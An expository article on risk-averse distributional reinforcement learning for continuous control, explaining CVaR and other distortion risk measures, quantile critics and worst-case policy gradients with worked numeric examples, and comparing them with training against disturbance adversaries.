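# Risk-averse distributional actor-critics for continuous control, compared with policies trained against disturbance adversaries

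## Random returns, risk and robustness in continuous control

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent acts, receives a numerical reward and faces a new situation, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In continuous control the actions are real numbers, such as the torques of a robot's motors. Most methods for these problems maximise the average total reward, but a robot with a good average can still fall over occasionally, so researchers have tried two other approaches. Some train agents that learn the whole probability distribution of the future total reward and give extra weight to low totals. Others train the agent alongside a disturbance adversary, a second agent that learns to apply forces that reduce the first agent's total reward.

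### A robot that may fall

In Walker2d, a benchmark task in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the robot is a torso on two legs, confined to a vertical plane. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes it as seven links with six motorised joints. The state is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment, here 17 joint angles and velocities. An action is a set of six torques, one per joint. The dynamics (the simulator's physics, including masses and friction) determine the next state from the current state and action, possibly with some randomness.

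The reward encodes the task. In the version of the walker task in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Zhang and Chen, 2020), the walker should go as fast as it can without falling, so it earns reward for moving forward and receives a large penalty for falling. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action.

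Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards from a given moment on:

$$Z = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the return Z, a sum of rewards, is random because the path of states and actions is random. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the mean of Z, which makes it risk-neutral.

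### Actor and critic

An agent that must set six torques at once cannot list its possible actions and compare them one by one. Actor-critic methods instead train two neural networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Training alternates between fitting the critic to recorded experience and shifting the actor's parameters in the direction that raises the critic's score. Singh and colleagues compute this direction with the chain rule, multiplying the derivative of the score with respect to the action by the derivative of the action with respect to the actor's parameters. Because the actor is updated only through the critic's score, it cannot respond to anything the score leaves out.

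A standard critic outputs the mean return only. Suppose the walker has two gaits, and each produces one of five equally likely returns (invented numbers):

| Gait | Worst run | Second | Third | Fourth | Best run | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 96 | 98 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 100 |
| Fast | 20 | 110 | 120 | 125 | 125 | 100 |

The fast gait earns a higher return than the steady gait ever does, except in the one run out of five where the robot falls. A mean-only critic outputs 100 for both gaits. If each of the fast gait's returns were one point higher, the actor would move towards the fast gait, even though the robot would still fall in one run out of five.

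*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) gives an even simpler example, in which one action gives no reward and the other gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability, where ε is a small positive number. An agent that maximises the mean chooses the second action however small ε is.

### Learning the whole distribution

A distributional critic estimates the return distribution: the probabilities of the various returns after a given action in a given state. What makes this learnable step by step is a recursion, the distributional Bellman equation, which Bellemare and colleagues write as

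$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(S',A')$$

Here s and a are the current state and action, R is the reward, S′ is the next state and A′ is the action the policy takes there. The D over the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though individual draws from them may differ. One can therefore sample a return for the current state and action by sampling a reward and a next state, letting the policy pick the next action, sampling a return from there, multiplying it by γ and adding the reward. For a fixed policy, applying this rule repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the true return distribution.

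Suppose the walker's next step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. With probability 0.8 the robot lands well and collects a return of 10 from there on. With probability 0.2 it stumbles and collects 0. The return from the current step is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 with probability 0.8, and 1 with probability 0.2. The ordinary Bellman equation keeps only the averages and yields 8.2, which is neither of the two possible returns.

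Learning the distribution of returns does not in itself make an agent cautious. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, noted that recent distributional agents before theirs still chose actions by the mean return alone, and Singh and colleagues said the same of two distributional actor-critics for continuous control. Those agents used the rest of the distribution to learn better. To become cautious, the actor needs to be trained on an objective other than the mean return.

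### Quantiles and the mean of the worst share

The quantile function, F⁻¹, is a convenient way to describe a return distribution for this purpose. It maps a probability level between 0 and 1 to the lowest return such that at least that share of outcomes falls at or below it. For the fast gait, it is 20 at levels up to 0.2, then 110 up to 0.4, 120 up to 0.6, and 125 above that. Averaging the function over all levels gives the mean return.

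Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the function over the low levels only. In the form that *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable policies, gives it, with the level written as α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst α share of returns. At α = 0.2 the fast gait scores 20 and the steady gait 96. At α = 0.4 the scores are 65 and 97. At α = 1 both score 100, because CVaR is then the plain mean. If the worst α share includes only part of an outcome's probability, only that part counts, so at α = 0.3 the fast gait scores (0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 110) / 0.3 = 50.

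Many papers instead define CVaR as the expected return given that the return does not exceed the α-quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ when there are only five possible outcomes. At α = 0.3, the conditional definition gives 65 for the fast gait because it includes the full probability of the second-worst outcome rather than half.

The meaning of the level also varies between papers. *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which combines a distributional critic with an actor-critic method that rewards varied actions, uses the convention above, in which a smaller level means more caution. Singh and colleagues reverse the scale, so that level 0 is risk-neutral. Their level 0.1 averages the worst 90% of returns, which corresponds to α = 0.9 here. This is very mild caution, but it is easy to misread as strong caution.

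CVaR uses only the returns up to its cut-off, while other distortion risk measures spread their weights over the whole quantile function. The cut-off also makes CVaR hard to estimate well. Ma and colleagues observe that only an α share of the data influences it, which is one return in ten when α = 0.1.

Adding CVaR to an actor-critic is simple in principle. The critic learns quantiles as before, and the actor maximizes the CVaR of those quantiles instead of their mean. *Every minute counts* (2026) applies this method outside robotics, to the power control of a wind farm, with a quantile critic and a CVaR term in the actor's loss.

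### Three kinds of trouble

"Risk" and "robustness" each cover more than one reason a walker might fall. *R2L*, for instance, uses "risk" both for variation due to chance in the process and for variation due to ignorance about the true state of the world.

One source of risk is chance inside the training simulator. The physics are the same in training and in use, but they contain a random element, so some runs go badly. The return distribution describes this variation. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it captures randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. A policy that maximises CVaR therefore addresses this risk by definition, provided the critic estimates the tail of that distribution fairly accurately.

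Tasks vary widely in how much randomness they contain. Ma and colleagues point out that the standard MuJoCo environments are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Once the state is known, returns can vary only if the policy chooses its actions at random. If the policy is also deterministic, the true return from any state is a single number, and its mean and its CVaR at every level equal that number. Singh and colleagues trained deterministic policies, and two of their three tasks, including Walker2d, are standard MuJoCo tasks. Unless something else in their set-up added randomness, the spread in their critic's output on those two tasks must have come largely from approximation error and from networks that kept changing during training. It is not obvious what a policy learns by avoiding the low end of that spread.

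Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by building tasks that include randomness. In one, a point mass has to reach a goal near a circular danger zone, where it incurs a penalty of 10 with probability 0.1 at the centre and lower probability towards the edge.

A policy can also do badly when the dynamics at deployment differ from the nominal dynamics, the settings used in training. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a walker that learns on carpet and then has to walk on ice, or whose mass has changed. This can happen even if nothing is random. Suppose the steady gait depends on good grip and returns 30 on ice in every run, while the fast gait returns 60. The carpet returns in the table above are compatible with this, so no reweighting of them, by CVaR or any other method, could have revealed that the steady gait does worse on ice.

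The theory of robust Markov decision processes treats this problem directly. It posits a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics and looks for the policy π whose mean return is best under the worst member P of the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[Z]$$

Here the objective is the lowest expected return over a set of possible dynamics. Grand-Clément shows that if this set is a general convex set, even evaluating one fixed policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Tractable versions therefore restrict the shape of the set.

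*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an inner risk measure for randomness under given transition probabilities and a separate outer one for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. An actor that maximises the CVaR of its critic's return distribution uses only the inner kind.

The remaining difficulty is an adversary. In Pinto and colleagues' scheme, it sees the same state as the walker, applies a force to each of the walker's feet, and receives the walker's reward with the sign reversed. Unlike random forces or ice that is equally slippery at every step, the adversary can time its forces for when the walker stands on one leg. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports separate tests for changed mass and friction, random noise on the actions, and a new adversary trained against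 each finished policy.

The adversary's strength needs a limit. Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the walker from doing its task, which leaves nothing to learn. Even with a limit, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can converge faster than the policy, which makes the disturbances overly aggressive and training unstable.

Pinto and colleagues wanted a walker that copes with ice. They trained it against an adversary because they hypothesized that errors in the model act like extra forces (higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points against the motion), so a policy that withstands every disturbance should also withstand changed conditions. Risk-averse training relies on a link between risk aversion and robustness, which Grand-Clément calls well known for decision processes. Singh and colleagues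 proposed CVaR as a remedy for the gap between simulator and reality. But CVaR is defined only over the training dynamics, so an argument or an experiment has to show whether a CVaR policy works on ice.

CVaR can refer to two different quantities here. Pinto and colleagues write their aim as a CVaR over simulators. Each possible set of dynamics has one expected return, and the CVaR is the mean of the worst α share of those expected returns. A distributional critic trained in a single simulator, such as one with a carpeted floor, estimates a CVaR over the returns of individual runs in that simulator.

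Caution lowers mean return in either case. If every return of the fast gait were 10 higher, its mean would be 110. An actor that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 would still pick the steady gait, whose CVaR is 96, compared with 30 for the fast gait. It would never fall on carpet, but its mean return there would be 10 points lower. It remains open whether weighting the bad tail in this way also produces the robustness that training against a disturbance adversary aims at, and how much mean return each method gives up.

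## Distortion risk measures and how they reweight returns

CVaR is one of many ways to weight the levels of the quantile function. A distortion function g describes any such weighting with one curve. It maps the interval from 0 to 1 to itself, never decreases, and satisfies g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Ma and colleagues define the distorted mean of a return Z as the integral of its quantile function against g:

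$$\rho_g(Z)=\int_0^1 F^{-1}(\tau)\,dg(\tau)=\int_0^1 g'(\tau)\,F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The slope g′(τ) is the weight on level τ. Where the slope is 2, a return counts twice as much as in the ordinary mean, and where it is 0, the return does not count. If g(τ) = τ, the slope is 1 everywhere and the distorted mean equals the ordinary mean.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent chooses between two actions, each with five equally likely returns. The risky action's returns are −10, 6, 10, 12 and 14, and the safe action's are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. For each action, the worst return covers quantile levels 0 to 0.2, so its weight is g(0.2). The second-worst has weight g(0.4) − g(0.2), and so on up to the best, which has weight 1 − g(0.8).

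In *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) write the same score using the cumulative distribution function, which maps each return to the probability of getting that return or less. They apply the distortion function to those probabilities and take the mean of the new distribution. If g(0.2) = 0.5, the agent evaluates the risky action as if the return of −10 occurred half the time.

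### Distorting probabilities instead of outcomes

Expected utility is the more familiar way to model caution. The agent keeps the true probabilities but applies a utility function U to each return before averaging. The agent is risk-averse if U is concave, meaning that each extra point of return adds less utility than the one before.

Distorted means come from a theory that does the reverse, Yaari's (1987) *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, which changed the independence axiom of expected utility. Under the usual axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer "X with probability p, otherwise W" to "Y with probability p, otherwise W". Yaari required independence for mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. In Dabney and colleagues' quantile-function formulation, the agent must still prefer X to Y after the quantile function of each is averaged with that of W.

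According to *The Dual Theory*, a page in EconPort's online economics handbook, preferences satisfy Yaari's axioms exactly when they rank gambles by the integral of f(G(t)) for some continuous, non-decreasing function f, where G(t) is the probability that the payoff exceeds t. Setting g(τ) = 1 − f(1 − τ) turns this integral into the distorted mean above. It is linear in payoffs and non-linear in probabilities, the opposite of expected utility.

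The two theories can disagree about the same pair of actions. With the utility function U(z) = √(z + 10), the risky action has an expected utility of 3.61 and the safe one 3.87, so the agent chooses the safe action. If every return increases by a fixed bonus of 100, the expected utilities become 10.78 for the risky action and 10.72 for the safe one, and the agent switches to the risky action. Under a distorted mean, the bonus adds exactly 100 to both scores, so the choice stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the choice either, which is useful in reinforcement learning because designers often rescale rewards.

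Distorted means have their own weakness, because adding the same chance of a bad outcome to two actions can erase the agent's preference between them. At α = 0.4, the safe action has a CVaR of 3.5 and the risky action has a CVaR of −2. Suppose that after the agent chooses, a coin flip replaces its return with −20 on heads and leaves it unchanged on tails. The worst 40% of outcomes are then all −20 for both actions, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though the choice matters just as much as before on tails. The independence axiom of expected utility rules this out. EconPort describes the anomalies of the dual theory as the exact reverse of those of expected utility.

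### CVaR, Wang and cumulative probability weighting

For CVaR at level α the distortion function is

$$g(\tau)=\min\{\tau/\alpha,\,1\}$$

CVaR's weight is 1/α up to level α and zero above it. At α = 0.4, each of the two worst returns in the example has a weight of 0.5, and the other three could take any values above those two without changing the score. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, call this a major drawback, which earlier work had named "blindness to success". One remedy among the measures they list is mean-CVaR, a weighted average of the plain mean and CVaR. With CVaR at α = 0.4, the mean would need about 80% of the weight for the risky action to score higher.

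The Wang measure, originally a tool for pricing financial and insurance risks, shifts the levels along a normal curve:

$$g(\tau)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+\lambda\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and λ is the shift. A positive λ makes the score risk-averse, and λ = 0 gives the mean. The weight at level τ is exp(−λΦ⁻¹(τ) − λ²/2), which falls smoothly as τ rises when λ is positive. With λ = 0.75, the weight is about 4.3 at level 0.01, 2.0 at level 0.1, 0.75 at the median and 0.29 at level 0.9, so good outcomes still count a little. At this λ, the weight exceeds 1 for roughly the lowest 35% of levels.

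Cumulative probability weighting, or CPW, comes from cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's model of how people choose between gambles. Its distortion function is

$$g(\tau)=\frac{\tau^{\eta}}{\big(\tau^{\eta}+(1-\tau)^{\eta}\big)^{1/\eta}}$$

η is usually set to 0.71, which is supposed to match human subjects. (Ma and colleagues credit the number to Tversky and Kahneman, while Dabney and colleagues credit Wu and Gonzalez.) The weight curve is a lopsided U, high for the worst and best outcomes and below 1 in the middle. Ma and colleagues describe the measure as a hybrid, neither strictly risk-averse nor strictly risk-seeking.

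These are the weights and scores for the five-outcome example:

| Score | Weights, worst to best return | Risky action | Safe action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0.500, 0.500, 0, 0, 0 | −2.0 | 3.5 |
| Wang, λ = 0.75 | 0.463, 0.227, 0.152, 0.102, 0.056 | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| CPW, η = 0.71 | 0.255, 0.140, 0.132, 0.155, 0.318 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

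An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.4 or this Wang score chooses the safe action, while one that maximises CPW still chooses the risky one. CPW gives the return of −10 more weight than the mean does (0.255 against 0.2), but it raises the weight of the return of 14 even more.

Slight risk aversion changes the choice in this example. Under CVaR, the two actions tie at α = 0.8, where both score 4.5, and any smaller α favours the safe action. Under the Wang measure, the choice switches at a shift of about 0.22.

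### Aversion throughout the distribution

Wang and CVaR differ from CPW in the shape of g. In economic decision theory, Cohen distinguishes weak from strong risk aversion. A weakly risk-averse agent prefers receiving the mean of a gamble for certain to taking the gamble. A strongly risk-averse agent also prefers any gamble to a mean-preserving spread of it, a gamble with the same mean but more dispersed outcomes. Under expected utility, the two are equivalent, and both hold exactly when U is concave.

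For distorted means, weak risk aversion requires only that g(τ) is at least τ at every level, so that the score never exceeds the mean. Strong risk aversion requires a concave g, meaning that its slope, which is the weight on each level, never increases. Moving one point of return from a lower level to a higher one leaves the mean unchanged but changes the score by the higher level's weight minus the lower level's. Some transfer of this kind therefore raises the score exactly when the weights increase somewhere, which a concave g rules out.

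CPW fails both tests. The safe action's returns are spaced evenly around 5, but its CPW score is 5.14, so an agent maximising CPW would prefer this gamble to a certain return of 5. Spreading the top two returns further apart, by lowering the fourth from 6 to 5 and raising the best from 7 to 8, increases the score by 0.16, because the best return has a weight of 0.318 and the fourth only 0.155. Spreading the bottom two, by lowering the worst from 3 to 2 and raising the second-worst from 4 to 5, reduces the score by 0.11. CPW therefore penalises spread among bad outcomes and rewards it among good ones, so whether a CPW agent looks cautious depends on which end of the distribution its actions affect.

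Moghimi and Ku work with spectral risk measures, which weight the quantile function by a curve that never rises with the quantile level. They note that these are the same as distorted means with a concave g, where the weight curve is g′. Another member of the family, which they call dual power, has g(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)^k. For a whole number k, the dual power measure is the expected value of the worst return from k independent runs. Setting k = 2 is enough to rank the safe action, which scores 4.2, above the risky action, which scores 2.1.

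### Coherence

A concave g also makes the measure coherent. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, apply this standard from finance to robots. They imagine a certification agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The deposit is the measure of risk, and they ask what rules a sensible agency would follow.

Four of their six axioms define coherence. In terms of returns instead of costs, which reverses some of the inequalities, they are:

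- Monotonicity: if one return is at least as high as another whatever happens, its score is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score, and likewise for any other non-negative factor.
- Superadditivity: the score of two returns together is at least the sum of their separate scores, because one may do well when the other does badly.

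Majumdar and Pavone add two more properties. Comonotone additivity means that if two returns rise and fall together, and so cannot hedge each other, the score of their sum equals the sum of their scores. Law invariance means that the score depends only on the probabilities of the returns, not on which events produce them.

Every distorted mean satisfies all of these except, in some cases, superadditivity. On this basis, *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes distortion measures in general from coherent distortion measures, which meet all six axioms. Majumdar and Pavone use "distortion risk metrics" only for the coherent ones. CPW would not qualify under their usage, although reinforcement learning papers routinely include it.

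CPW breaks the rule for two robots that each earn 10 or 0 with equal probability, where one earns 10 exactly when the other earns 0. Together they always earn 10, so CPW scores the pair at 10. With η = 0.71, it scores each robot alone at about 5.4, for a sum of about 10.8. CPW therefore gives a lower score to the combined return, even though combining the returns removes all the risk.

CVaR is coherent, as *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a review of tail risk measures, also notes, but value at risk, a single quantile of the distribution, is not. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 market risk guidelines.

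Superadditivity probably matters less to a single walker choosing torques than to a bank adding up positions. For the walker, the more useful consequence of a concave g is that no policy can improve its score by making the return more variable around the same mean.

### A cautious score outside the class

Not every sensible measure of downside risk is a distorted mean. Ma and colleagues also use mean-semideviation, which subtracts a penalty for returns below the mean:

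$$\rho(Z)=\mathbb{E}[Z]-c\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\min(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z],\,0)^2\big]}$$

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a variance penalty, this one applies only to returns below the mean. In the example, only −10 and 6 lie below the risky action's mean of 6.4, and the square root is 7.34. With c = 1, the risky action scores −0.94. The safe action's square root is 1 and its score is 4, so the agent again chooses the safe action.

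No distortion function reproduces the mean-semideviation score, because the penalty depends on how far each return lies from the mean and not only on its rank. Under a distortion risk measure, when two actions' returns are added rank by rank, worst with worst and best with best, the score of the sum equals the sum of the separate scores (comonotone additivity). Here the summed returns are −7, 10, 15, 18 and 21. Their mean-semideviation score is 3.15, but the separate scores add up to 3.06. With CVaR at 0.4, the summed returns score 1.5, which equals the sum of the separate scores, −2 and 3.5.

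### Estimating the score from a critic

A distributional critic supplies estimated quantiles at a limited number of levels, so the integral has to become a sum. Ma and colleagues give two ways to do this. With N evenly spaced levels τᵢ, they are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F^{-1}\big(g^{-1}(\tau_i)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g'(\tau_i)\,F^{-1}(\tau_i)$$

The sum on the left applies the inverse of g to each level, then averages the quantiles at the new levels with equal weight. For CVaR, the inverse is multiplication by α, so at α = 0.1 all the levels fall between 0 and 0.1. For the Wang measure, the inverse is the same normal shift with the sign of λ reversed. This method needs a formula for the inverse and a critic that can return a quantile at any level.

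The sum on the right leaves the levels unchanged and multiplies each quantile by the slope of g. Ma and colleagues use this sum mainly for CPW, whose inverse has no closed form.

For CVaR, moving the levels makes better use of the critic than weighting them. Dabney and colleagues use 32 levels when their agent chooses an action. If 32 evenly spaced levels cover the whole range and α = 0.1, only the lowest three have a non-zero weight. Each of those three has a weight of 10/32, so they add up to about 0.94 instead of 1, and a guaranteed return of 100 would be valued at about 94 unless the weights are rescaled.

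Both sums can be far off when they use few quantile levels. With levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and a Wang shift of 0.75, moving the levels gives the risky action a score of 1.6 and weighting by slope gives 0.9, while the exact value is 0.25. The error comes from the lowest levels, where the Wang weight climbs too steeply for five points to approximate well.

### Clashing conventions

The same name and parameter can mean opposite things in different papers. The most confusing case is the work on implicit quantile networks by Dabney and colleagues, from which later papers took much of their notation. Their agent draws a level τ uniformly, applies the distortion to τ, and takes the quantile at the resulting level. Their distortion function therefore corresponds to g⁻¹ in the left-hand sum above, not to g.

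For the Wang measure, this reverses the sign of the parameter. Dabney and colleagues use the same formula as Ma and colleagues, with a normal shift inside Φ, but their version is risk-averse for negative shifts. Using Ma and colleagues' setting of 0.75 in that version would produce a risk-seeking agent. In the five-outcome example, the risky action would score 10.8 instead of 0.25, and the safe one 5.9 instead of 4.1. Moghimi and Ku write the Wang weight as exp(αΦ⁻¹(u) − α²/2), which is also risk-averse when α is negative.

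Results for "CPW(0.71)" from the two papers are for two different measures, which treat the tails in opposite ways. Applied to the sampled level, the function with η = 0.71 pulls levels towards the middle, so extreme returns count for less, as Dabney and colleagues report. In the version of Ma and colleagues, extreme returns count for more. With the five returns, the Dabney version scores the risky action at about 7.0, above its mean of 6.4, because the return of −10 has a weight of only 0.135. The safe action scores 4.8.

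Dabney and colleagues also write their score as an integral of the quantile function against their distortion, as though the distortion were g. This integral matches their sampling rule only if we replace the distortion with its inverse. For CVaR, for example, their distortion multiplies the level by η. Sampling levels this way correctly averages the lowest η share of returns, but the integral would give η times the ordinary mean.

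CVaR settings are easy to misread because Singh and colleagues reverse the usual scale, making 0 risk-neutral. Their critic supplies 51 samples, so a setting of 0.1 drops only the six highest. Only a setting of 0.5 means the same on both scales. Majumdar and Pavone define CVaR for costs, so they average the upper tail, where the bad outcomes are.

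## How the algorithms learn a return distribution and train a policy on it

A distortion measure operates on a quantile function, which the agent has to learn from experience while its policy keeps changing. Dabney and colleagues' 2018 method, implicit quantile networks (IQN), learned this function for Atari games, in which the agent picks one of at most 18 joystick moves. Later algorithms for continuous control reused parts of IQN but needed another way to choose actions.

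### Learning quantiles from recorded steps

IQN takes the quantile level as an input, whereas its predecessor QR-DQN had a separate output for each of a fixed set of levels. Given a state s and a level τ, IQN outputs Z_τ(s, a), an estimate of the τ-quantile of the return, for every action a. To combine τ with the state, the network computes 64 cosines from τ, passes them through a trained layer, and multiplies the result element by element with the features it has extracted from the game screen. The agent can then estimate any quantile, and a uniformly random τ gives a random draw from the estimated return distribution.

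Training uses recorded steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. For each step, the agent draws one set of random levels τᵢ for the current state and another set τ′ⱼ for the next state, and computes an error for every pair:

$$\delta_{ij}=r+\gamma\,Z_{\tau'_j}(s',a')-Z_{\tau_i}(s,a)$$

The first two terms form the target, a possible return given what happened on this step, and the last term is the current prediction for level τᵢ. Their difference is a temporal-difference error because it compares estimates made one step apart. Each level's prediction is compared with the targets from all levels because the worst tenth of returns from the current state need not come from the worst tenth at each next state. For a walker that sometimes stumbles, the worst tenth may all come from the one next state in which it has stumbled.

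The quantile Huber loss turns the errors into a training signal:

$$\ell_\tau(\delta)=\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}\{\delta<0\}\big|\,\frac{L_\kappa(\delta)}{\kappa},\qquad L_\kappa(\delta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta|\le\kappa\\ \kappa\,(|\delta|-\tfrac12\kappa) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The indicator 𝟙{δ < 0} is 1 if the target lies below the prediction and 0 otherwise. Targets above the prediction therefore pull it up with weight τ, and targets below pull it down with weight 1 − τ.

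In the five-outcome example, the risky action has returns of −10, 6, 10, 12 and 14. If the network currently predicts 0 for level 0.1, one target in five lies below the prediction. The downward pull is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the upward pull is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the prediction falls. If it fell below −10, every target would pull it back up, so without the Huber part it settles at −10, the correct quantile.

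The Huber part makes a target's pull proportional to its distance from the prediction when that distance is less than κ. This smooths training but adds a bias. With κ = 1, which Singh and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both use, the prediction settles at −9.56.

That bias is small here, but it depends on the scale of the rewards. If we divide every reward by 100 and keep κ = 1, all the errors fall in the quadratic range, and the prediction for level 0.1 settles at −0.037. That is −3.7 on the original scale, much less negative than the worst outcome. A critic trained with a fixed κ may therefore rank actions differently when the rewards are rescaled, even though a distorted mean ranks them the same way at any scale. The problem is minor when the possible returns are spread over a range much wider than κ.

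Dabney and colleagues varied the number of levels in each set from 1 to 64 on six Atari games. Eight levels per set gave most of the long-term benefit.

To choose an action, the agent averages the network's outputs for each action at 32 distorted levels, which for CVaR all lie between 0 and α, and takes the action with the highest average. The same rule picks the next action a′ in the error formula, but the levels τ′ⱼ in the target stay uniform. The critic therefore learns the full, undistorted return distribution of an agent that acts cautiously.

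In two of the six games, Asterix and Assault, the risk-averse versions had much higher mean scores than the risk-neutral one, even though they were not maximising the mean. CVaR at 0.1 did somewhat worse than the risk-neutral version in two other games. Dabney and colleagues did not settle on a cause but suggested that caution may help an agent survive longer, which earns points in many games.

### Replacing the search over actions with a gradient

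IQN chooses an action by comparing every available one, which is impossible for a walker with six continuous torques. Even ten settings per torque would give a million combinations, and estimating 32 quantiles for each would take 32 million estimates per decision. During training, the agent would have to repeat this search for the next action in every recorded step it learns from. Singh and colleagues rule out IQN for continuous actions because it is a value-based method with no separate policy network.

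Actor-critic methods avoid the search by making the action an input of the critic. The score ρ of the estimated return distribution is then a differentiable function of the action, and the actor's parameters θ can follow its slope:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a\,\rho\big(Z(s,a)\big)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big]$$

The states s come from a replay buffer, a store of recorded steps. Since a distorted mean is a weighted sum of quantiles, its slope is the same weighted sum of the quantiles' slopes. Suppose slightly more knee torque raises each of the four better returns of a five-outcome distribution at a rate of 2 per unit of torque and lowers the worst at a rate of 5. The slope of the mean is (4 × 2 − 5)/5 = 0.6, so a risk-neutral actor increases the torque. The slope of CVaR at 0.2 is −5, so a risk-averse actor reduces it.

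This takes much less computation than a search, but the actor's update uses only the critic's slope at the current action, so it can miss a better action far away. The critic's slopes must be accurate as well as its values, but the loss trains only the values.

The CVaR gradient can train different kinds of actor. *RAMAC* (2025), which learns from a fixed dataset, pairs an IQN critic with a diffusion or flow network as the actor. This network turns random noise into an action and can represent several separate clusters of good actions. RAMAC passes the CVaR gradient back through the whole process that generates the action. A second term in the actor's loss keeps actions close to those in the dataset, where the critic has training data.

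The actor and critic also have to train together. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) considers a shortcut: train a critic for an existing policy, then choose the action with the best lower percentile of return in each state. The paper rejects this because the critic's distribution assumes that the existing policy chooses every action after the first. If that policy is reckless, a cautious first action looks little better than a reckless one.

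### Worst-case policy gradients

Tang and colleagues modelled the return from each state and action as a Gaussian, so their critic outputs only a mean Q and a variance σ². They built on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method.

The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation. The variance has its own recursion, which they print in a longer form. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it reduces to

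$$\sigma^2(s,a)=\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2(s',a')\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the next state is known, and the second is the uncertainty about which next state it will be. The walker in the earlier example earns a reward of 1 and then, with γ = 0.9, either lands well (probability 0.8, later return 10) or stumbles (probability 0.2, later return 0). The first term is zero because the next state determines the later return. The variance of the later return is 16, so σ² = 0.81 × 16 = 12.96 and the standard deviation is 3.6.

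A recorded step has only one next state, so the agent cannot compute the second term from it. The longer form replaces that term with an estimate that is correct on average. In the example, the variance target is 32.8 for a step that ends in a good landing and −66.2 for one that ends in a stumble. Negative targets are a problem because the critic's loss uses standard deviations. An implementation therefore needs a lower limit on the target, which the printed algorithm does not give.

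The loss is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted and target Gaussians. In one dimension, this is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations.

A Gaussian is convenient because its CVaR has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=Q-\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The actor follows the gradient of the mean minus a multiple of the gradient of the standard deviation, computed without sampling. Both networks also take the level α as an input. α is drawn at random for each training episode, so one policy covers the whole range from cautious to risk-neutral.

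However, the paper prints a different multiple, φ(α)/Φ(α), which leaves out the step from the level α to the corresponding point Φ⁻¹(α) on the normal curve. The difference is large:

| Level α | Printed penalty, in standard deviations | Correct penalty | CVaR level the printed penalty actually gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 2.06 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
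| 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.84 |

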